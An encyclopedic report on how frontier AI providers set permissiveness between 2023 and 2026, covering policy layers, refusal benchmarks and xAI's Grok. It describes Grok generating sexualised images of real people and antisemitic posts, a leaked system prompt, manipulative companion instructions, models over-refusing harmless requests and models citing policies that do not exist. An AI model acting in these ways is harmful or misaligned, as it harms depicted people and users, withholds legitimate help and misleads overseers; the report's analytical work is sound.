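# Permissiveness as competition among frontier AI providers, 2023 to 2026

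## What permissiveness means and where a provider sets it

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica in ChatGPT for verified adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the feature for December in a post on X, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*. OpenAI delayed it twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

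Decisions like these set a model's permissiveness: how much the provider lets users do with it, in its written rules and in the model's actual behaviour. Every frontier provider, meaning a company whose general-purpose models are among the most capable available, has to make them. Some have made looseness part of the pitch. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presents its chatbot Grok as less restrained than the competition, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted. OpenAI has meanwhile rewritten its own rules several times, loosening some and tightening others. A few other dates from the period:

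- May 2024: OpenAI publishes the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave.
- February 2025: OpenAI issues a new version that embraces "intellectual freedom".
- July 2025: xAI releases an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode for adult content.
- January 2026: after users turn Grok on photographs of real women and children, xAI blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing.
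- October 2026: OpenAI reorganises the Model Spec around five values, harm minimisation among them.

### The layers of restriction

A provider can restrict its model in at least eight places. They differ in who controls them, how fast a change takes effect and how much of the change the public can see.

A company that publishes open weights (the model's parameters, for anyone to download, run and modify) sets conditions on their use in a public licence. It can write different terms for its next model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, put a filter in front of them, or close the account of someone who misuses them. OpenAI accepted these limits in August 2025, when it released two open-weight models for teams that want to run models on their own infrastructure (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

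Customers of a hosted service accept a usage policy, the contract terms on what they may use the model for. The company can rewrite this policy on its own, and doing so does not change the model itself. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, reserves the right to modify its terms in its *Terms of Service* (2026). Readers can trace such changes because xAI keeps old versions online and outside archives compare them. For example, Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* counted seven new mentions of "content harmful to children" in one revision of X's rules.

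A provider can set permissiveness in a model specification, a published document on how it wants the model to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* separates hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. The rule against helping a user make a bomb is a hard rule, but the rule against abusing a user is a default, so the model should generally comply when a user asks to be mocked. OpenAI could therefore make its models more permissive by turning a hard rule into a default, without deleting any of the rule's text.

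Any OpenAI employee may propose a change to its Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company has issued at least six dated versions since February 2025, which readers can compare line by line. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did so for the version that OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he judged it "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor. Anthropic, a rival, works from its own written "constitution".

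The Spec is a target for training, and OpenAI tries to write it up to three months ahead of its models. The company concedes that training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach the wrong behaviour and can never cover every case. When OpenAI published the October 2026 version, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Permissiveness can also shift unintentionally. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of replies, but monitoring tools detected a rise in content flags. Outsiders learn of such shifts from a release note, if the company writes one, or by testing the model.

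The system prompt is text that the provider places ahead of every conversation, and one person can change it in minutes. On 14 May 2025, somebody altered the prompt of Grok's account on X without authorisation. xAI said the change had bypassed its code review (Neowin, *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*). Grok briefly answered questions on nearly any topic with warnings about "white genocide" (Salvaggio 2026, *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*). xAI then began to publish its prompts, but this made the layer only partly visible. When the company blamed a line in the prompt for Grok's antisemitic replies that July, the software developer Simon Willison could not find the line in the published history.

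Providers also run classifiers, separate models that screen requests or replies and block some of them. A classifier typically returns a score, and the provider sets the score at which the system intervenes. Engineers can move that threshold without retraining the main model. Users notice a blocked reply but cannot see the threshold, so an unannounced loosening of it is among the hardest changes to document.

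Other restrictions depend on who is asking. OpenAI estimates from behaviour whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, according to the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). xAI sets a minimum age of 13 and requires a parent's permission up to 17, but Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* found that Grok had minimal means of identifying minors. SpaceXSI claims the right to suspend users without notice and "at our sole discretion", though they can appeal by e-mail. The public rarely sees individual decisions of this kind.

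Finally, a company's leadership can decline to release something, or release it only to some customers. In October 2026 OpenAI offered its life-sciences model GPT-6 Rosalind Research to a limited set of approved research customers (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI's leadership also dropped the erotica plan, and the public could see that decision only because Altman had already announced the plan.

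### One request: editing a photo of a real person

From late December 2025, large numbers of X users asked Grok to sexualise photographs of women, for example by showing a woman they knew in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimate that Grok's account publicly posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in response.

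A licence would matter only if the user ran an open-weight image model at home. For a hosted product the contract comes first, and xAI's already prohibited much of this. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January of that year, barred "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", violating a person's privacy and sexualising children. Whether it covered a bikini picture of an adult was open to argument. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) leaves much less room for argument because it lists "undressing or nudifying real persons" as a violation. The company had added that clause by 12 July 2026, when ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company terms, captured it. OpenAI's rule is broader. Its *Usage policies*, in the copy hosted by the data company Databricks, forbid using anyone's likeness, including in photorealistic images, without consent, which would cover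 even a decent edit.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) names both bomb-making and violating personal privacy as things the model should never give detailed instructions for.

Salvaggio traces an image request through the technical layers where a provider can restrict it. A developer can strip pornography from the training data, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E. It can also write the system prompt to discourage such images, whereas xAI told Grok in its public system prompt that the words "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily imply someone under age. Many systems rewrite the user's request before the image model receives it, and the provider can refuse the request or make it harmless at that point. After generation, an image classifier can block the picture. Grok already marked some images as unsafe for work and made viewers click to see them, so xAI could have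 used the same detection to block them. Salvaggio argues from the public design and cites no internal documents, so he makes a strong case about what xAI could have done but does not address who decided what.

xAI's first response came at the level of accounts. X's safety team warned users that prompting for illegal images could cost them their accounts, and it announced no change to the model, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). A ban comes too late for the woman in the picture, because Grok has by then posted it.

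On 14 January 2026 the company turned to filters. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block on editing real people into revealing clothing applied to every user on X, including premium subscribers. The rule for newly generated images was narrower. Grok would refuse to generate real people in such clothing only where the law forbids it, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Researchers later told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced "nudification", but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that Grok was still hosting such images months afterwards.

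xAI had already made its decisions about the last layer, release. It launched the image tool with a "spicy" mode and let Grok post its pictures directly to a social network. xAI had a written rule against pornographic likenesses for a year before Grok made these images, and within weeks of the outcry it added filters that reduced them. Its usage policy alone would therefore have been a very poor guide to its permissiveness.

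### Four kinds of use

Complaints that a model is "censored", and complaints that it is unsafe, often run together four things that a provider can loosen separately.

Limits on contested opinions are the easiest to loosen. In February 2025 OpenAI encouraged its models to give thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, on the principle that no idea is "inherently off limits for discussion". In the same text, OpenAI kept its ban on bomb-making instructions. Explaining both sides of the abortion debate, for example, exposes nobody to direct harm, although pushing one side on millions of users might.

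Sexual and violent material ranges from a bloody short story to an image of abuse, and the main distinction within it is whether a real person appears. According to IBTimes UK, Musk has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films. This is different from allowing users to generate nude images of real people.

With dangerous technical help, such as instructions for a weapon, the concern is what someone may do with it offline. xAI has the reputation of being the most permissive provider, but its policies of January 2025 and August 2026 use identical words to ban the development of "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". The unchanged wording is weak evidence of what Grok will actually explain.

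Military and surveillance use differs again because the customer is often a state, and the restrictions are mostly in contracts. OpenAI must review and approve use for national security or intelligence purposes. It also prohibits facial recognition databases without the subjects' consent and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. SpaceXSI forbids espionage but has no clause specifically about military or intelligence customers.

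### Whom a restriction protects

OpenAI states three goals for the Model Spec: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm "to users or others", and to maintain its "license to operate". A restriction may therefore be meant to protect the user, other people or the company.

OpenAI extended its self-harm guidance to signs of delusion and mania in October 2025 to protect users. A company that avoids crude jokes because advertisers or investors might object is protecting its reputation. The ban on nudified photographs protects the person in the photograph, who is not the user. An adult user can arguably waive a protection that exists for his own good, and a company can decide to accept embarrassment, but neither can consent for the person in the photograph.

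The reported objections to ChatGPT's adult mode concerned its effects on users, including children, and on the company. OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment, and investors worried about reputational risk, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*. The businessman Mark Cuban had warned that children would get past the age check and parents would abandon ChatGPT (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*).

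A floor is a minimum protection, above all for people other than the user, that a provider keeps whatever its customers ask. Floor durability is whether that protection survives when a rival drops it, a customer pays for its removal or a government objects to it. On paper, a hard rule in OpenAI's Model Spec comes closest to a floor, although OpenAI can rewrite it whenever its staff agree. xAI's block on photo edits resembled a floor in one way from the start, because it applied to paying subscribers too. Its limit on newly generated images looks less like a floor, because it goes no further than local law.

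### Three explanations for looser rules

A provider may relax a restriction under competition, because its customers can get the same thing from a rival. It may be correcting over-refusal, in which a model refused harmless requests because they resembled harmful ones. Or it may be giving way to political pressure from a government that objects to the restriction, as a critic or as a customer.

OpenAI's erotica announcement shows how hard it can be to tell a correction of over-refusal from a response to competition. Altman presented the change as a correction, saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health, and so less useful to many people who had no such problems. But O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, pointed out that OpenAI would not be the first company to try to profit from sexualised AI, which suggests competition. A provider losing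 customers to a looser rival would have good reason to call its own loosening a correction, so its stated reasons are not enough to identify its motive. The timing of the change, who had asked for it and what the model had been refusing beforehand are better evidence.

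## How permissiveness is measured, and what the measurements show

Researchers measure permissiveness by sending a model a fixed list of requests and counting how many it refuses. Several groups have done this since 2024, and their rankings of the same companies differ widely. OpenAI, for example, came second of eight companies in one and sixteenth of 19 in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked and how they counted the replies.

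### How a refusal study works

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) first wrote 141 requests for help with protein design, a field where the same work can be used for drug research or to cause harm. The requests are in 47 groups of three. Those in each group are for the same job, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, but with different targets. In one group the targets are a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. If a model helps with the first and refuses the third, the target is the likely reason, because the requests are otherwise nearly the same.

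Researchers then send each request several times, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a request that it answered a minute earlier. Weidener and colleagues sent every request five times to each of 19 models. Of the 13,395 requests sent, six got no usable reply because of technical errors.

Next, a judge, usually another language model working from written criteria, sorts the replies. A simple scheme has three categories: complete answers, evasive answers and refusals. Weidener and colleagues used five categories to distinguish refusals from replies that answer a narrower question or leave out important steps.

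The last step is a division:

refusal rate = replies judged to be refusals ÷ (number of requests × runs per request)

Weidener and colleagues' figures for two models show how much the result can depend on which categories count as refusals. The table covers only the 47 requests with the most dangerous targets, or 235 replies per model. The counts were calculated from the percentages.

| Judge's verdict | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) |
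|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 38 (16.2%) | 77 (32.8%) |
| Partial answer | 151 (64.3%) | 50 (21.3%) |
| Indirect refusal | 25 (10.6%) | 35 (14.9%) |
| Direct refusal | 15 (6.4%) | 64 (27.2%) |
| No usable reply | 6 (2.6%) | 9 (3.8%) |

If we add up direct and indirect refusals, Gemini refused 17.0% of the time and GPT-5.4 Mini 42.1%, so Gemini looks far more permissive. If we count full answers instead, GPT-5.4 Mini gave twice as many and the order reverses. We can put both views into one score:

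score = (full answers + w × partial answers) ÷ all replies

Here w is the value of a partial answer, from 0 (worthless) to 1 (as good as a full one). The two models tie when 38 + 151w = 77 + 50w, which gives a w of about 0.39. If a partial answer is worth more than that, Gemini is the more permissive model. The right value depends on what the partial answers contain, which a count doesn't measure.

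Counting partial answers along with refusals has little effect on the overall ranking of models. Weidener and colleagues ranked models by refusals alone and by refusals plus partial answers, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order. The choice matters most for models that hedge a lot.

### Errors by the judge

Judge models also differ from one another in their verdicts. SpeechMap, a public project run by the pseudonymous developer xlr8harder, tests whether models will write contentious speech. For a long time it used OpenAI's GPT-4o as its judge. Judging took up about a third of the project's spending, so the developer chose a cheaper model, xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, which cut the cost of judging one model's replies from $9.91 to $0.66.

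During the search, most candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of a sample of replies. Most of the disagreement was over evasive replies. The developer reviewed 60 replies on which the other judges broadly disagreed with GPT-4o, and concluded that some of GPT-4o's verdicts were wrong.

Rescoring all 569,000 stored replies with the new judge changed about 5% of the verdicts. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the average share of complete answers barely moved, from 63.8% to 63.6%. But Anthropic's score fell from 42.9 to 39.3, and its Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 27.1% to 20.8% on the same replies. A gap of three or four points between two companies on SpeechMap may therefore come from the judge.

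Like the old judge, the new one comes from a company that SpeechMap ranks. This is a fair worry, but xAI's score moved by no more than a point after the switch. Weidener and colleagues avoided the problem by taking the majority verdict of three judges from companies whose models they were not testing. All three disagreed on only 2% of replies, and nearly always about the type of refusal rather than whether the model had refused.

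Other researchers avoid model judges or check them against people. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) used seven automated classifiers, one for each type of request, and staff labelled 390 replies without seeing the automated verdicts. The staff and the classifiers agreed 97% of the time. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) searched for replies that open with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This method takes little computing power and anyone can repeat it, but it misses replies that politely dodge the question.

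### Rankings on political speech

SpeechMap published its first results in April 2025. xAI's Grok 3 answered 96.2% of the requests, against 71.3% for the tested models overall, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots* reported that OpenAI's models had become more reluctant to answer political requests over time. The GPT-4.1 models, OpenAI's newest at that point, were somewhat more willing but still refused more often than its early models.

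SpeechMap later added a company index, which averages the scores of all the models a company has released, month by month over about six months, and gives the newest ones the most weight. In the first index, xAI ranked first of 19 companies, the French company Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth.

According to the same update, xAI's Grok 4 Fast had scored about 78%, low for the company. xAI then changed the model's system prompt to reduce refusals, and someone from the company asked the developer for a new test. The scores rose to 94.1% for the reasoning version and 97.9% for the non-reasoning version. We have only the developer's account of this, but it is good evidence that at least one company wants to defend its permissiveness score. It also shows how much a provider can loosen a model without retraining it.

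xAI has since lost first place to Mistral. Its Grok 4.20 scored 98.2% with reasoning and only 62.6% without, and the second figure pulled down the company's average. xAI may not have intended this. The developer suggests that training a model to reason can change its other behaviour if nobody is monitoring for it. Mistral's score was high from the start. Its Mistral Large 3 had already reached 98.1%, a hair above Grok 4, and the developer thinks people underrate how consistently the company has released models with few restrictions.

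Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models. They ranked xAI's Grok 4 first, followed by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, with Alibaba and DeepSeek at the bottom. OpenAI and Anthropic ranked much higher than on SpeechMap, where Mistral came first or second rather than sixth.

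The main reason is that the think tank scored more than replies. Its ranking also counted the company's written policies, its openness about training, the reasons it gives users when it restricts content, and its support for media literacy. On the replies alone, the most open models came from xAI, Meta and Mistral, which is much closer to SpeechMap's results. The replies are a better guide to what a model will write, while the full ranking is better for judging how a company treats free expression in general. The sample is also small. With 64 requests per model, one extra refusal moves the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

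Both projects measure willingness to write what the user asked for, and a model can fail at this without refusing. Researchers at Princeton University, working with the think tank, asked models for social media posts opposing a given view. Some models instead wrote posts supporting the view 22% of the time, according to The Future of Free Speech's *New Report* (2025). A judge that only looked for refusals would count these posts as answers.

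### Loose on one subject, strict on another

The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions and that Meta funds through a trust, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It asked them for flyers and satirical poems criticising leaders and governments, yes-or-no opinions about them, and arguments or poems endorsing violence against them. The requests covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

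The models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the freer places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Every request came from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking. In both groups, the refusal rate was 41% for opinions and above 90% for violence.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board's report shortens to Claude Sonnet 4, wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It refused all five against each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes said that it would not target any political leader, although it had just done so. The Board could not tell whether these differences came from training data or deliberate choices. Local law is probably not the whole explanation, because the model refused 47.5% of critical requests about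 Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with 7.5% for the other four free places. The model may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems.

The Board's models refused flyers more often than poems, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that most models were more willing to argue for a position in the abstract than to write a social media post supporting it. In both cases, models were more cautious about text that someone could use in a campaign.

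The same companies' results are quite different for biology. The table compares the Board's figures with those of Weidener and colleagues, using the most similar models the two groups tested. Only the DeepSeek model is the same in both.

| Provider | Critical flyers and poems refused, freer / restrictive places (Oversight Board) | Violent material refused (Oversight Board) | Protein design refused, harmless / most dangerous targets (Weidener and colleagues) |
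|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 16% / 59% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | over 97% | 32% / 100% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| OpenAI | 23% / 24% (GPT-5.2) | over 97% | 58% / 88% (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | 1% / 30% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 96% | 4% / 17% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 0% / 0% (Grok 4 Fast) | 73% | 3% / 82% (Grok 4.20) |
| DeepSeek | 7% / 35% (DeepSeek V3.2) | over 97% | 0% / 1% (DeepSeek V3.2) |

xAI's models will criticise anybody, but Grok 4.20 refused most requests involving a dangerous toxin or pathogen. DeepSeek V3.2 has nearly the opposite profile. It refused a third of the requests to criticise restrictive governments and almost nothing in biology. Even a single model can be uneven within politics. Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused to write a critical flyer or poem and was among the most reluctant to give an opinion, yet it argued that violence against the authorities was justified in 46% of cases,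 the highest rate of any model.

Across all 141 biology requests, strict refusals ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.4%, consistent with Mistral's place on SpeechMap. Kimi over-refused heavily, rejecting 91.5% of the requests about harmless human proteins, so a high refusal rate is not necessarily a sign of care.

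Weidener and colleagues therefore subtracted the refusal rate for harmless targets from the rate for the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, while Kimi scored only 0.038. The measure assumes that a model should refuse requests about dangerous targets. This is debatable because the researchers framed every request as legitimate research, and a protein that binds a toxin may be a first step toward an antidote.

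A better test of floors used 15 further requests that explicitly aimed to make something more harmful and had no medical or defensive purpose. Each model received every request five times. Grok 4.20, GPT-5.5, Kimi and all four Claude models refused all 75 times. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 refused once. So xAI, the company best known for selling permissiveness, kept this protection for third parties, while Mistral, which promotes permissiveness less, mostly did not.

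### Older models against newer ones

If competition were steadily making models more permissive, newer models would refuse less than their predecessors, and they often do. For example, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found fewer refusals in 2025 than in a similar exercise in 2024.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested four models, and later their successors, with the same 726 requests, half of them text and half combining text with images. Professional red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, wrote the requests to draw out help with illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Human raters scored the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, producing 82,256 ratings. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less than Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both newer models also gave harmful replies more often.

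These requests were meant to be harmful, so the decline in refusals can't be only a correction of over-refusal. Some of the decline might be harmless, since a model can answer a harmful request with safe advice, but the rise in harmful replies suggests that not all of it was. Claude remained the safest family throughout, largely because it refused so often, and Mistral's Pixtral models remained the most harmful.

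Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues come closer to measuring over-refusal, because their requests were harmless. They asked 16 open-weight models to do three classification tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. The prompts told the model to answer as a particular kind of person. Averaged over the models, the false refusal rate was 1.37% for the first task, 5.64% for politeness and 14.68% for offensiveness.

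Meta's Llama 2 13B refused to rate offensiveness 87% of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. The refusal rate of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 17% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. The rate for Google's Gemma rose from 0.19% for the first-generation 7B model to 13% for the second-generation 9B model. Refusals also varied with the persona the model was assigned, from 14.67% for a Black person to 4.24% for an able-bodied person. The models were refusing because of words in the prompt that had no bearing on the danger of the task, so Meta and Alibaba had a fault to correct regardless of what their rivals were doing.

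Anthropic's models did not become steadily more permissive on biology either. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused about a third of Weidener and colleagues' requests about harmless proteins, while Opus 4.7 refused 77%. All three refused every request about the most dangerous targets, so Opus 4.7 was stricter only where there was little danger. In the same period, xAI moved in the opposite direction by removing refusals from Grok 4 Fast. Anthropic's own direction varied by subject, since Ford and colleagues found the newer Claude model more permissive on general misuse.

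### What a refusal rate leaves out

A refusal rate measures a model's behaviour and is weak evidence of a company's written rules. Asking the model about those rules does not help either, since the Oversight Board found models citing policies that apparently did not exist and warned that the reasons models give for refusing are not reliable explanations. To find out whether a company changed its policy, a researcher has to read the policy.

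Nearly all these studies also test the models through an API, the interface for software developers, rather than through an app. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' optional content filters. Its figures therefore leave out much of what an ordinary user meets, such as the app's own system prompt, age checks and account bans. In an early test, Quartz instead sent 20 requests to the consumer version of each of five chatbots and found Google's the most restricted.

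Some filters remain even when a model is used through an API, and outsiders can't separate their effects from the model's. Of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models in the main biology test, 2,218 had "safety policy" as the recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues think this points to a few standard refusal messages rather than case-by-case reasoning, and they treat the result as a measurement of Anthropic's whole service.

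Measured refusal rates also depend on the system prompt the tester uses. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on five models, using 36 of their requests. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, but those of the Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon models changed by between 26.7 and 86.7 points. A model's place in a ranking may therefore partly reflect the researchers' choice of prompt. This is also a reason to be careful with companies' own claims of fewer false refusals. Weidener and colleagues note that, for scientific work, there is no shared test to support those claims.

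Finally, a rate does not measure whether an answer would have done harm. A judge that records a full answer about a toxin has checked only that the model addressed the task, not whether the protein would work or whether a stranger could make it. The harm ratings that Ford and colleagues collected come closer to measuring harm, but their scale put refusals and harmless answers together at the bottom, so a model could score well just by declining. A model can also do damage while appearing helpful. DeepSeek V3.2 gave the Oversight Board 60 clear yes-or-no replies about Chinese leaders and institutions, all of them favourable, and a refusal study would count each one as an answer.

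## xAI's Grok: fewer restrictions as a selling point

xAI advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals before most people could try it. Musk founded the company in 2023, when the leading AI laboratories were years ahead, and it announced its first chatbot on 3 November of that year. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023), the company promised that Grok had "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

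xAI published test results in the same announcement, and they help to explain the pitch. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects, the first Grok model scored 73%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored 70% and GPT-4 86.4%. A company whose model was not the best needed some other reason for people to choose it. xAI offered two: Grok could read posts on X as they appeared, and it would discuss things that other chatbots wouldn't. Musk gave the second a political edge by contrasting a "maximally truth-seeking" Grok with "woke" competitors, according to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation published in February 2026.

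xAI did not explain which questions counted as spicy or what it had done to the model to make it answer them. It did name two limits. It wanted to empower users "subject to the law", and it promised to work on safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use". A request that is legal, or not clearly illegal, but harms one particular person falls outside both. Grok's worst trouble came from requests of that kind.

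### Modes and prompts, February to July 2025

In February 2025 xAI added an "unhinged" mode, which users could switch on themselves. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) later found conspiracy, argumentative, romantic and sexy modes as well, each with its own tone and content limits. The modes probably used the same model with different instructions. xAI advertised the modes mainly through their names, and in an FAQ of May 2025 it described Grok as willing to answer "almost any question".

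xAI withheld these modes from people who said they were under 18. But its website did not ask visitors their age, and anyone could lie to the app. The modes also made Grok harder to police. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, argued in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* that a company which draws no hard line at unpleasant material ends up with more grey areas.

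xAI was not always in favour of fewer restrictions. In February 2025, the month in which it launched the unhinged mode, a user got Grok to reveal an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to The Irish Times' *How Elon Musk's rogue Grok chatbot became a cautionary AI tale*, a report first published by the Financial Times.

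By the summer Musk was complaining about Grok's answers. When it accurately stated that right-wing political violence in the US had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media". Over a weekend in early July, xAI added an instruction to the system prompt that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could back them up. Another line told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Musk had already advertised the update on X, writing that his team had "improved @Grok significantly", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*.

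By Tuesday Grok was praising Hitler, repeating stereotypes about Jewish surnames and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction that day and announced a ban on hate speech "before Grok posts on X", which suggests a filter on replies. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI still released its next model on Wednesday.

The timing suggests that the prompt was the cause but does not prove it. xAI had asked for "well substantiated" claims, and Grok's were not. xAI later blamed a line that Willison could not find in the published prompts. Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and users, including neo-Nazi accounts, did goad it. If Musk was right, the problem was too much of the compliance that xAI had been selling. A former xAI employee told the Financial Times that staff were trying to force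 Grok toward a particular view without enough safety testing, probably under pressure from Musk.

### Companions and "Spicy" mode

xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime companion, a few weeks after Musk left his government post in May 2025 and returned to the company's offices. The company set her behaviour mainly through written instructions, which Siddiqui and colleagues obtained in source code from Grok's website and verified. xAI told Ani to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to be "always a little horny". It told another companion to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now", and told a third how to revive a stalled conversation. Musk publicly alluded to Ani's sexual side.

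A permissive model complies when an adult asks for a sexual conversation, but xAI wrote its companion characters to start one and keep it going. Common Sense Media's testers found that users could raise their "relationship level" and unlock special clothing, and that the app sent notifications inviting them to continue sexual scenes. In long conversations, a red panda character meant for teenagers began to reply in the voices of the adult companions.

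Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, followed in August 2025, after employees and selected influencers had tested early versions. Paying subscribers could choose a "Spicy" setting to generate short videos with partial nudity, according to MediaPost's *xAI Invites Grok Users To Create Not-Safe-For-Work Videos In Seconds*. xAI had changed both what its filters allowed and what it was willing to release as a product.

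People at xAI promoted the feature. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Musk called Grok Imagine "optimized for maximum fun". xAI employee Mati Roy wrote on X that it had "a spicy mode that can do nudity", and added that it would make photorealistic videos of people. He later deleted both posts, according to PetaPixel's *xAI's Grok AI Lets Users Create 'Spicy' NSFW Images and Videos*.

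Jess Weatherbed, a reporter for The Verge, got topless videos of Taylor Swift the first time she used Grok Imagine, without asking for nudity. She noted that Google's and OpenAI's video generators had safeguards against both nudity and celebrity deepfakes. *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, a statement by RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, cited her test and warned that the setting would let any user commit abuse. Grok Imagine did have some limits on depicting real people, and refused to show a pregnant Trump. But xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic likenesses of people, and the product's filters did not enforce the ban.

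### What former employees described

The Washington Post's account is the fullest evidence of how xAI made these choices. Siddiqui and colleagues interviewed more than half a dozen former X and xAI employees, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to detailed requests for comment.

In the spring of 2025, according to this account, xAI asked members of its human data team to sign a waiver warning that their work would expose them to "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content". The team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's replies so that engineers can improve them. Soon after the waiver, human resources instructed the team in a note to ask job candidates whether they were comfortable with explicit material.

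xAI also changed its labelling rules. It had advised staff on several teams to skip sexual material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer, a person working on the image generator had heard that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. Another employee, who worked on audio, described regularly training Grok on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence. Outsiders can't see how Grok is trained, so without these former employees the public would know only that it had become more explicit.

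Musk championed a new measure called "user active seconds", the time people spent talking to the chatbot. xAI's safety team, responsible for preventing major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. At X, safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. From that spring onwards, the person working on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time.

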